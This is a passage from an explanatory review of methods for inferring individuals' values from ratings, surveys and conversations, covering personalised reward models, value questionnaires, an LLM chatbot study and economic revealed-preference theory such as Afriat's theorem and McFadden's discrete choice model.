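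Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns shared starting weights that are easy to adapt to a new person from a few examples. During training, the system copies these weights for each person and adjusts the copy slightly to fit some of that person's choices. It then tests the adjusted copy on the person's other choices and updates the starting weights and the base functions to improve the results. People whose choices are hard to predict count more in this update.

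This works much like shrinkage, because a short adjustment leaves a person's weights near the shared starting point. On PRISM, each person has two weights and the step size is 0.001, so the weights probably move very little. When the researchers fitted each person's weights separately, accuracy for new people fell by nearly two percentage points to 63.1%, which is lower than the shared model's accuracy.

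Even with this method, accuracy averaged 38% for the tenth of new people it predicted worst, well below chance. This could reflect luck rather than a failure on people with unusual tastes, because PRISM has only enough comparisons for about ten test choices per person. If the method were right 65% of the time for everyone, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. Comparing this figure between methods is more informative, but giving extra weight to hard-to-predict people raised it by less than one point.

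### Methods that report uncertainty

All these methods produce one set of weights per person, so a profile based on three answers looks as definite as one based on 300. Lee and colleagues instead describe each person by a probability distribution, in a method called Variational Reward Factorization. A neural network turns every choice into an estimate of the person's position in a space of preferences, with a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The method then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with small variances:

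position = sum of (estimate ÷ variance) / sum of (1 ÷ variance)

variance of the position = 1 / sum of (1 ÷ variance).

If one choice gives an estimated position of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 4 with a variance of 0.5, the combined estimate is (1 + 8)/(1 + 2) = 3, with a variance of 1/3. The person's weights depend on how close this distribution is to the distributions of several shared preference styles.

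The method also makes less confident predictions when the styles that apply to a person give conflicting scores for a choice. If the weighted average difference between two answers' scores is 2, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the higher-scoring one. If the styles' differences have a variance of 8 around that average, the new method predicts 73%. On PRISM, the method reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. On a dataset of summaries with 150 training examples per person, the gap grew slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points.

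The reported uncertainty reflects the amount of data. In one illustration, a person with 19 consistent choices had a narrow distribution, while one with three had a wide one. But the formula doesn't use disagreement between a person's choices. If the variances are equal, two choices that both suggest a position of 1 give the same combined result as one that suggests 0 and another that suggests 2. Lee and colleagues show a person with varied tastes whose distribution was wider than that of someone with the same number of more consistent choices. Under the formula, this can only be because the network assigned larger variances to the first person's individual choices.

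In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to decide when to stop asking questions. Their system infers a person's values from survey answers instead of ratings, and represents them as 32 unnamed numbers, each with a variance. The researchers trained it on the World Values Survey, using 5,652 people in the United States and Britain who had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. They held out 848 of them for testing.

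VISTA selects the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's. On average it stopped after 8.1 of 131 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would bring. One question was enough for 43.5% of that improvement, and two for 70.1%. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions with 31.2%. VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, where it stopped after about a quarter of the questions with 62.5% of the improvement.

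Eight answers can't determine 32 independent numbers. If every question has two possible answers, eight questions have only 256 possible sets of answers, so people who answer the same eight questions can get at most 256 different profiles. VISTA predicts well because people's answers are related. Somebody who says religion is important in their life is more likely to hold traditional views on other subjects, and VISTA uses such patterns to fill in the rest of the profile. A religious person with unusual views on immigration may therefore get a profile that is wrong about immigration.

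PReF and VISTA also choose questions for different purposes: PReF to reduce uncertainty about a person's weights, and VISTA to predict a particular set of answers. If a value has little influence on those answers, VISTA may stop before asking about it. This is sensible for prediction but leaves the description of the person incomplete.

### Predicting a choice or identifying a person

A population average can predict a person's choices well and still misdescribe the person, like the profile that Drift's rule gave Ana. Suppose the average weights are 1 for caring and 0.25 for tradition, while Ana's are 1 and −0.25. If the two posts in every pair differ by one point on each value, both profiles always favour the more caring post. Only pairs of posts that are nearly equal on caring would show that Ana dislikes posts about tradition.

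The best evidence from real people suggests that a shared model provides most of the benefit currently possible from personalisation. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model, and the second was the same model trained on all PRISM participants' choices together. The third had the same training plus a component fitted to the individual, and the fourth relied on a written description of the person. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on everyone's choices 4.3 points above the unmodified one and the individually fitted model 5.8 points above it, so individual fitting added only about 1.5 points.

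Changed preferences are probably not the main reason for this small gain. When participants reread the description of their ideal chatbot they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree. Participants' inconsistency also limits what any model can predict. They both rated and ranked the four chatbots after each conversation, and they ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 69% of the time.

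To find out whether a profile describes an individual, a designer needs checks other than predictive accuracy. One is to swap people's profiles. Xu and colleagues found that on the World Values Survey, predictions were 8.7 points more accurate with a person's own profile than with somebody else's, so VISTA captures something specific to individuals. They also found a correlation of 0.73 between people's positions on VISTA's main axis, which runs roughly from secular to religious and traditional views, and the positions implied by answers withheld from the system. That is good evidence for one broad dimension, but little evidence about the others.

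Split-half agreement tests whether each weight is stable. The designer randomly splits each person's ratings in half, fits a profile to each half, and correlates the two estimates of each weight across people. In the example where k is 20, people with 20 ratings have ten in each half, and the expected correlation is 10/(10 + 20), or about 0.33. The formula 2r/(1 + r) converts this correlation, r, into the reliability of a profile based on all 20 ratings, which is 0.5. This equals n/(n + k), so the designer can also use the check to decide how strongly to shrink each weight.

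The designer should make this comparison across people, one value at a time. Ana's two half-profiles might look alike just because both have shrunk towards the same average. High agreement also doesn't prove that a weight is correct, because a consistent classifier error affects both halves equally.

An interval for each weight shows which parts of a profile the ratings support. In the table for Ana, the interval is ±0.44 before she rates anything and ±0.31 after 20 ratings, so most of the initial uncertainty remains. A designer could show only the weights whose intervals exclude zero and leave the rest blank. Other comparisons are useful too, because if the average weight on caring is high, Ana's interval may exclude zero even though her ratings have added almost nothing.

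Designers can also test a method on simulated people whose weights they know. They assign weights to a thousand imaginary people, combine these with the scores of real posts to generate noisy ratings, and check whether the fit recovers the weights. Bose et al. and Shenfeld et al. both created simulated users with known tastes, but mainly reported how well their methods predicted choices or improved answers. Comparing the weights directly would be harder for them because the axes of learned base functions are arbitrary, and they would first have to align those axes with the real ones.

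Such a simulation makes the inference too easy if it assumes that the classifier's scores are perfect and everyone's ratings follow a weighted sum. A realistic one would add errors like those found in audits of classifiers and give each imaginary person as few ratings as real people supply. It should also report results separately for people far from the average. In the shrinkage example with 20 ratings, the squared error for somebody like Ana is three times the population average.

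## Comparing inferred profiles with people's own accounts of their values

Swapping profiles between people and splitting ratings in half can show that Ana's profile is specific to her and stable, but not that it describes her values. To check that, a designer needs another account of her values, most obviously her own. Her answers also contain errors, so when they disagree with her fitted weights, either could be wrong.

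### Questionnaires, essays and sliders

The current version of the PVQ has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of the 19 Schwartz values. One description is "It is important to them to care for nature." Respondents say how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), so they don't have to rate abstract words such as "universalism".

The researcher centres the scores by averaging the respondent's three answers for each value and then subtracting the respondent's average over all 57 answers. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses this procedure. The table shows this calculation for Ana and Ben.

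| | Average of all 57 answers | Caring answers | Caring, centred | Tradition answers | Tradition, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.2 | 6, 5, 6 | 1.47 | 4, 4, 3 | −0.53 |
| Ben | 2.9 | 5, 4, 4 | 1.43 | 3, 2, 2 | −0.57 |

Before centring, Ana seems to value both caring and tradition more than Ben does. Afterwards their priorities are almost the same, because centring removes a general habit of giving high or low answers. Centring doesn't correct for a habit of staying near the middle of the scale, which pushes all the centred scores towards zero. A Korean participant in the study by Yun and colleagues thought she had stayed near the middle, and attributed this to her nationality.

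Centred scores average zero for everyone, so nobody can score high on everything, and Ana's −0.53 is a low priority, not opposition to tradition.

Researchers can avoid a fixed list of values by asking people to write about their own. For *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 people to spend at least six minutes describing the values that guide their lives. Software found words that tended to occur together, and the researchers grouped them into 16 themes, such as faith, family and honesty. A person's score for a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it.

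People can also set the weights themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave X users a slider for each of the 19 values, with a definition beside it. Each slider runs from −1 (show me less of this) to 1 (show me more). Its setting is that value's weight in the ranking, so the feed changes as the user moves it.

### Errors in self-reports

People may describe the person they would like to be, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. Yun and colleagues told participants to answer as they are, but one participant still described the survey as a chance to "make yourself feel better". Centring can't remove this bias if somebody exaggerates only the admirable values.

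Wording causes other errors. One participant found it hard to answer a PVQ item about a person who wants their country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Two others later realized that they had misunderstood some of the questions. Sliders have similar problems, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consulted a cultural psychologist to find simpler names for several values. Users also have to guess how a setting will change their feed, and some who could move all 19 sliders complained that there were too many options.

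Researchers usually check a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a value's items agree. If k items have an average correlation of r with one another and vary equally,

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an average correlation of 0.4 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.67 and two give 0.57. The PVQ's alphas vary widely between values. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) reports alphas from 0.60 for tradition to 0.86 for achievement among 7,633 Americans. In *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014), Reddit users completed a 21-item version with two or three items per value, and the alphas ranged from 0.27 to 0.78. Schwartz defends low alphas by arguing that some items for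 the same value are meant to cover different goals. Chen and colleagues nevertheless combined the ten values into five broader dimensions to get more reliable scores.

The questionnaire's reliability limits how well any inferred profile can match it. If a value's questionnaire scores have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect measure of that value would correlate with them at only √0.6, or about 0.77. As with split-half agreement, high reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone may exaggerate their kindness on all three caring items.

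### Values in people's own words

Boyd and colleagues argue that fixed questionnaires miss much of what people care about. Their participants wrote essays and also completed the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people rate the importance of 57 items as guiding principles. The themes in the essays correlated only weakly with the survey scores. As expected, people who wrote about religion tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, but writing about work wasn't noticeably related to any of the survey's ten values.

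The researchers then tested whether the value themes or the survey scores were more closely related to behaviour. Each participant had written about everything they had done in the past week, and the software found 27 themes in these essays, such as chores, gaming and pet care. The value themes were related to 14 of these behaviour themes, and the survey scores were related to six.

This is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it seems. The researchers counted any correlation of at least 0.1, a level at which one measure accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other. The 16 value themes also offered more chances of a match than the ten survey scores. More importantly, the same person wrote both essays in the same session. Somebody who likes writing about their children will probably do so in both, whether or not family guides their decisions.

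The team found the same pattern in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had taken the survey. This time they excluded words in the value themes from the behaviour themes. But both sets of themes still came from the same status updates, so a shared writing style could again explain part of the result.

Word counts can also misread a short essay. To show what the survey misses, Boyd and colleagues present an 84-word essay that scored 4.76% for the theme of work, compared with an average of 1.10%. That score corresponds to four words, and the essay contains exactly four of the theme's listed example words: "work", "hard", and "best" twice. Neither use of "best" is about work: the phrases are "I try my best to maintain a positive attitude" and "hoping for the best". A current language model would be unlikely to make this mistake, but it would still have only 84 words of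 evidence.

### Recognising a feed ranked by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people recognise a feed ranked by values they have stated directly. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 141 American X users completed the PVQ. The researchers took each person's four highest-scoring values that appeared in their feed and ranked its posts by one value at a time. Participants saw the top 20 posts from each ranking beside the top 20 in X's original order, without labels, and chose the feed that contained more of the named value. They were right in 76.1% of 564 trials, where guessing would give 50%.

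Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time and feeds ranked by self-direction in action 62% of the time. They recognised feeds ranked by interpersonal conformity 47% of the time, no better than guessing, though only 17 people saw such a feed. The researchers suggest that some values are harder to explain. X's own ranking may also favour some values already, which would leave less difference between the two feeds.

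This experiment tests the classifier, the ranking and people's understanding of the definitions, but not whether the PVQ measured their values correctly. Even if Ana's PVQ score for caring were far too high, she could still tell which feed contained more caring posts.

In the second experiment, 250 people set sliders to create a feed that matched their values. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that could move one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Participants then looked at new posts from their own feeds and tried to identify the ranking that used their settings. They were right in 63.4% of trials. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Among people who had moved more than one, the number of sliders made no significant difference to accuracy.

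Combined weights are probably harder to recognise because very different posts can get the same total. If Ana sets both caring and tradition to 1, a post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for tradition ranks the same as one that scores 3 for each, so her feed may not look like it is about either value even when it follows her settings exactly.

### Why two direct methods disagree

Everyone in the second experiment also completed the PVQ, which gave the researchers two direct accounts of each person's values. For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the researchers correlated each person's 19 slider settings with their 19 PVQ scores. The average correlation was 0.39. It was positive for 44 people but statistically significant for only 18 of them, partly because 19 values is a small sample for such a test.

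Some of the gap may come from how people use sliders. Suppose Ana's PVQ scores are evenly spaced, and she sets the sliders for her three highest-scoring values to 1 and leaves the other 16 at 0. Her settings are consistent with her survey, but the correlation between them is only 0.63, because the 16 values she left at 0 all have different PVQ scores.

The two methods also measure different things. The imaginary user Jeanne turned up the achievement slider without being ambitious. Similarly, Ana might consider her family's safety very important but turn down personal security because the posts that express it are mostly about burglaries. The instructions told participants to match the feed to their values, but participants could see the posts change as they moved each slider and may have responded to the posts instead.

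Participants completed the PVQ before they set the sliders in the same session, which if anything should have made their answers more consistent. Even so, the two correlated at only about 0.4. Fitted weights that correlated with the PVQ at 0.4 would therefore match it about as well as people's own slider settings do. That wouldn't show the weights were right, because they could still be almost uncorrelated with the sliders.

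### Early attempts to predict questionnaire answers

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to predict people's questionnaire scores from their digital traces. Chen and colleagues recruited 799 Reddit users and collected up to 1,000 of each person's most recent posts and comments. They counted how often each person used words from about 60 categories, such as family, anger and certainty. A classifier then used these counts to predict whether the person was above or below the median on each of five broad value dimensions.

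The measure of success was the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random person from the upper half than to one from the lower half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best classifiers' results ranged from 0.56 for self-enhancement to 0.61 for openness to change and hedonism. Several of the patterns behind these predictions were plausible. For instance, people who scored high on conservation swore less.

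Kalimeri and colleagues used a much larger sample and a different kind of data, a month's record of the websites or phone apps each person used. They predicted whether each person was in the upper or lower half for each value. The scores were again around 0.60, and the highest were 0.62 for universalism and 0.63 for the group of values called conservation. The same method scored 0.90 for gender, so the data could predict some characteristics well, but not values. They recorded only the names of websites, so a visit to Wikipedia looked the same whether somebody was reading about prayer or motorcycles.

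A score of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between the prediction and the questionnaire, assuming both follow a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues concluded that word use can help rank a large group of people but can't accurately classify an individual. These methods are old, and a modern language model can use the meaning of a post as well as the words in it.

### A month of conversation

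*AI and My Values* tests a language model on a similar task. Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties, from 15 cultural backgrounds, through personal and professional networks. Each chatted with "Day", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values in its instructions. Participants sent an average of 159 messages over about 24 days. They then completed the PVQ, and a language model used their chats to predict their answers to the same 57 items.

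The model's profiles agreed moderately with the survey, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. Its answers to individual items matched the participants' exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Two random answers on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

Even these figures overstate how well the model told people apart, because people share many priorities. For self-direction in thought, 75% of the model's answers were within one point of the participant's, but the weighted kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.01. If nearly everybody rates independent thinking at 5 or 6, a model can come close every time without any information about the individual. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values. That average is much closer than 0.58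 to the results of the earlier studies, although kappa and a correlation aren't strictly comparable and a sample of 20 people is too small for precise estimates.

The participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their survey answers and one from the model's. Fifteen chose the survey chart as the better representation and five chose the model's. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who preferred the survey chart is about 53% to 89%. Participants may also have favoured the survey chart because they recognised the pattern of their own answers.

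Many of the model's errors came from assuming that participants didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One participant had answered 5 to the item about a secure and stable country, but the model answered 2 because the subject had never come up. Other errors came from reading too much into small details. Another participant had given himself 5 for wanting to be wealthy, but the model gave him 2, citing a cheap kebab he had mentioned having for lunch. A third had described herself as "embarrassed to exist", and the model concluded that avoiding public shame was very important to her, although she said she didn't much care what other people thought.

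Koo and colleagues partly address the first problem by using a separate code for "no evidence." Without this code, their model gave low ratings to values that people hadn't discussed. A system that fits weights to ratings needs a similar option for values that never appeared in a person's feed.

None of these studies fits weights to ratings. What people write can include reasons, but likes and dislikes don't, so moderate success with a month of conversation doesn't show that a month of likes would give the same result.

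### Which account to believe

One argument for trusting behaviour is that values are supposed to guide what people do. If Ana says she values nature but never does anything for it, her answer may reflect only how she likes to think of herself. A participant in *AI and My Values* had talked himself into doing a PhD, but admitted that his wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat". He later conceded that the model sometimes captured his real position better than his survey answers.

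But a gap between someone's stated values and their behaviour doesn't prove that the stated values are false. Someone who keeps failing to quit smoking may still value their health. Another participant rated herself 5 for caring about nature, while the model gave her 2. She thought the low score was fair in one sense, because she did little for nature, but maintained that she cared about it a lot. Both scores can be right, because she was rating what mattered to her and the model was rating what she talked about doing.

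Behaviour also depends on the setting. Koo and colleagues analysed 79 chat histories from 18 people and built a separate profile for each relationship or group. One student's messages expressed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Another participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. The researchers argue that neither the PVQ nor a profile from chats is more authentic, and that one shouldn't automatically treat what people express as a noisy measure of an underlying trait.

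Which evidence to use therefore depends on what the designer wants to claim. The fitted weights are more relevant for predicting which posts Ana will like, while her slider settings are more relevant for determining what she wants to see. Her values are the goals she treats as guides, so her considered answer about them should normally count for more than weights fitted to a single feed. Her ratings can still give her a reason to reconsider that answer.

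### Letting people correct the profile

Showing Ana the inferred profile gives her that opportunity, and she has information the system lacks. In the study by Koo and colleagues, participants could open the conversations behind each score. One rejected a low score for universalism because it rested on a joke the model had taken literally. Another exchange looked threatening and religious, but it was an inside joke about the film *The Exorcist*. Reading the conversations also persuaded some participants to accept their scores. One man whose profile contradicted his earlier answers decided after reading them that he couldn't dispute the scores.

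Such a change of mind isn't always a correction. The participant who had never mentioned national security to his model began to agree with its explanation that he didn't really think about the subject. Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The explanation was fluent and written in the first person, but its only evidence was that the topic hadn't come up. Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, which shows how persuasive the profiles were but doesn't establish that they were accurate.

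People may also accept a description because it is vague or pleasant. In another part of the study, participants rated, from 1 to 6, how much an AI's answers to personal questions sounded like them.

| What the AI's answers were based on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.83 |
| The participant's 19 survey scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.27 |

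The answers based on random values averaged slightly above the middle of the scale, and Yun and colleagues report that people sometimes gave them middling scores because they were nice or general. If Ana only says that a profile sounds right, that is little evidence for it. The designer should also show her somebody else's profile and compare her reactions.

If Ana answers the PVQ before she sees the inferred profile, the profile can't influence her answers. Koo and colleagues used this order, and also asked people in advance how they thought they differed between relationships. People's expectations matched the direction of the system's result 71% of the time, excluding neutral answers. The questions covered only differences that the system had found statistically significant, so agreement on smaller ones could be lower.

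Yun and colleagues recommend showing the reasons for and against each inference, its uncertainty, and the messages it relies on. For a profile fitted to ratings, the equivalent is to show Ana the posts behind each weight so that she can correct the step that went wrong. In her original four ratings, both her dislike of the procession and her lukewarm +1 for the grandmother's recipe imply the weight of −0.25 on tradition. If she explains that she was only annoyed with the person who posted the procession, and the designer deletes that rating, the weight stays at −0.25 because of the recipe rating. If she adds that she saw only 2 points of caring in the recipe post, not 4, the weight becomes 0.

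Ana might instead accept all the ratings and scores but insist that she values tradition. She might set a slider for it to +0.25, although her fitted weight is −0.25. Keeping both numbers, and recording that Ana values tradition but tends to mark down posts about it, would be more informative than averaging them. The average would be 0, which would describe her as indifferent to tradition, and neither her ratings nor her own account suggests that.

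## Revealed preference in economics and what ratings lack

Economists have studied what behaviour alone can show since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based only on what they buy. Samuelson hoped to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac. Utility is a number for how much a person likes an option, and nobody can observe it.

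Samuelson's idea is that if Ana buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Under his consistency rule, the weak axiom, she should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of purchases (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that a researcher knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. In practice, researchers only have a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what follows from such a list.

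### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

Let p be the list of prices on some occasion and x the quantities Ana buys, so that p·x is what she spends. Her basket is revealed preferred to any other basket that would have cost the same or less at those prices, and strictly revealed preferred to any that would have cost less. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket A to basket B, then B must not be strictly revealed preferred to A.

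Suppose Ana buys fruit on two days.

| Day | Price of an apple, a pear | Ana buys | She spends | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2, 1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 | 4 |

On Monday, Ana could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining 1 on more fruit. If she prefers more of each fruit to less, she must like Monday's basket better. But by the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies that she likes Tuesday's basket better. If she always prefers more of each fruit to less, no stable set of preferences explains both purchases.

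Afriat's theorem says that if a list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of them, and that if it violates GARP, no utility function in which more is better can do so. The theorem also provides a calculation. The purchases pass if and only if there are numbers u, one per purchase, and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

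For Ana's fruit, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

The theorem requires the assumption that more is better, or at least the weaker one that some small change to any basket would improve it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that without such an assumption, any list of purchases could come from a person who is indifferent between all baskets.

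*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions can fit purchases that pass the test. If Ana had bought 3 apples and 1 pear on Monday, and 1 apple and 3 pears on Tuesday, she would have passed. But each basket would have cost 7 on the other day, more than the 5 she spent, so her purchases wouldn't show which basket she likes better. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that purchases establish a ranking only if every utility function that fits them gives that ranking. By that standard, a designer should report only what all the well-fitting value profiles have in common, rather than a single set of weights.

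### How badly a person fails, and how easily

Economists also measure how serious a violation is. To calculate the Afriat efficiency index, they shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Ana's index is 0.8, because each day she passed up a basket that cost 4 when she spent 5. Economists usually interpret this to mean that she wasted up to a fifth of her money by choosing inconsistently.

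Passing the test is impressive only if an inconsistent person would probably have failed. Suppose somebody spends 5 each day on a random mix of the two fruits, with fractions allowed. They violate GARP only if each day's basket would have cost less than 5 on the other day. One third of the possible baskets on each day meet that condition, so the chance of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. Economists call this chance the power of the test. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure that compares the share of real people who pass with the share of random shoppers who would. If 95% of real people passed this test, their pass rate would be only six points higher than the random shoppers' 89%. Tests with more budgets usually have greater power.

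Choices that don't fit a model can also be informative. Data on household spending often contradict the model of a single consumer, so economists developed models in which household members have separate preferences and bargain with each other. A social media account shared by two people could produce similar contradictions, and so could one person whose impulses conflict with their reflective preferences.

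### What a record of likes leaves out

Ana gives up nothing when she likes a post, because she can like as many as she wants. Liking the post about the house fire therefore doesn't show that she prefers it to the one about the procession, which she may never have seen.

| | Purchases on a budget | Choices between two posts | Likes or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person turned down | Every other affordable basket | One known post | Often unknown |
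| What choosing costs | Other goods, at known prices | The other post | Nothing |
| What would contradict a stable ranking | A cycle with a strict step | A cycle | Nothing, if the person rates each post once |

If Ana scores each post once, her scores form a consistent ranking even if she chose them at random. If a weighted sum of classifier scores predicts her ratings badly, she may be inconsistent, the classifier may be wrong, or an important dimension may be missing. GARP avoids the last two problems because it compares whole baskets and requires no list of the qualities that matter to her.

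Pairwise choices provide part of the consistency test that ratings lack. Ana's choices contradict each other if they form a cycle, in which she chooses the fire post over the recipe, the recipe over the procession, and the procession over the fire post. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle among three posts 25% of the time. With Ana's weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a cycle about 3% of the time. Across 20 separate sets of three similar posts, the coin-tosser would average five cycles and Ana fewer than one.

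A designer could also give people a budget, like the ten coins in the study of news curation by Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia. Every post in that study had the same price. If posts about caring instead cost one coin in the first round and two in the second, while posts about tradition cost two and then one, the designer could apply GARP to the results.

Ratings have one advantage over purchases because they can be negative. If Ana disliked posts about tradition, she would buy none. But by Afriat's theorem, any purchases that satisfy GARP also fit someone who likes every kind of post to some extent, so hers could never prove her dislike. A score of −1 is at least direct evidence of it.

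### Goods as bundles of characteristics

GARP alone can't predict demand for a product that nobody has sold before. Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, first published in 1966) proposes that people want the characteristics of goods, not the goods themselves. It assumes that goods supply several characteristics in fixed proportions. A loaf of bread, for instance, supplies both fibre and calories, and a shopper can't buy only the fibre. Value profiles treat posts the same way. The grandmother's recipe supplies 4 points of caring and 4 of tradition, and Ana has to take both.

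Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, developed a statistical method for choices between such options. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, he began in 1965, when a graduate student asked him for help with data on where California's highway department put its freeways. In his random utility model, the utility of option j is

U_j = V_j + ε_j.

V is usually a weighted sum of the attributes that the researcher observes, and ε covers everything else that affects the choice. The person picks the option with the highest U. If the ε terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of choosing j is

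P(j) = exp(V_j) / (sum of exp(V) over all the options).

With two options, this is the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that for commuters in some city, V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.5 × dollars.

| | Minutes | Cost | V | Share before the train opens | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 | $6 | −4.5 | 27% | 16% |
| Bus | 50 | $2 | −3.5 | 73% | 42% |
| Train | 30 | $4 | −3.5 | – | 42% |

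The model can forecast the train's share before anyone has ridden it, just as Ana's weights can rank posts she has never seen. In Access Magazine, McFadden describes using BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, as an "acid test" of this ability. The official forecast was that 15% of travellers would use it. McFadden predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

That success is good evidence that weights on characteristics can forecast what a population will do. It is weaker evidence for value profiles, partly because a forecast can be right on average while many individuals' weights are wrong. McFadden's attributes were also easier to measure. Commuters may misjudge how long a journey takes, but a researcher can check the time against a timetable. The best available check on how much caring a post expresses is other readers' opinions.

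Prices also provide a common unit. In the example, an extra minute lowers utility as much as an extra 10 cents, so the commuters value an hour at $6. This ratio doesn't depend on how erratically people choose. A weight on caring has no such unit unless the designer adds one, such as coins or reading time. Fares can also change for reasons unrelated to a commuter's tastes, whereas a feed's algorithm selects posts based on the user's tastes.

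In McFadden's approach, missing dimensions become part of ε and can still distort the other weights. The textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Bayesian Methods* stresses that the randomness in the model comes from what the analyst doesn't know, not from the consumer's behavior. Ana may know exactly why she chose a post, and her choice looks random only because the designer didn't record the reason.

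Near-duplicates cause another error. Suppose the new option in the table were a second bus, identical to the first except for its colour. The formula would still predict that the car's share falls from 27% to 16%, although commuters would have no new reason to stop driving. The formula treats the two buses' ε terms as independent, when they would be almost identical. Feeds contain many near-duplicates, such as ten posts about the same match.

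### Choices that depend on the setting

People sometimes choose differently from the same options because the order, the default or the time of day has changed. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call such features ancillary conditions and hold that they shouldn't count in judging which option is better for the person. They replace revealed preference with a stricter relation, in which a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, this relation contains no cycles, however inconsistent the person's choices are. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other relation can rank more options without sometimes overruling one of the person's choices.

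The drawback is that some options remain unranked. Suppose Ana's weight on humour is always 0.3, but her weight on caring is 0.5 during the day and 0.2 late at night.

| Post | Caring | Humour | Total by day | Total at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

She always chooses C over the others, but she prefers A to B by day and B to A at night. Bernheim and Rangel would leave A and B unranked. A model that used her average weight on caring, 0.35, would give A 1.4 points and B 1.2, hiding the conflict.

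To rank A and B, somebody has to decide whether the daytime or night-time choice counts. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. One could trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, or the later one because people appreciate a reward fully only when it is in front of them. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. They allow an economist to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, but want the reasons stated openly.

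They also make no claim about what the person really wants, since they define their criterion by choices rather than the goals behind them. A value profile is supposed to describe Ana's goals, so its designer has to make such a claim.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that researchers usually see each person choose in only one setting, so they can't tell who is consistent. They show that a few extra assumptions can recover some of the missing information. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data if they have to opt in, and 65% do so if they have to opt out. Four assumptions are needed:

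- The default doesn't change what customers prefer.
- It is unrelated to which customers face it, as it would be if the company assigned it at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

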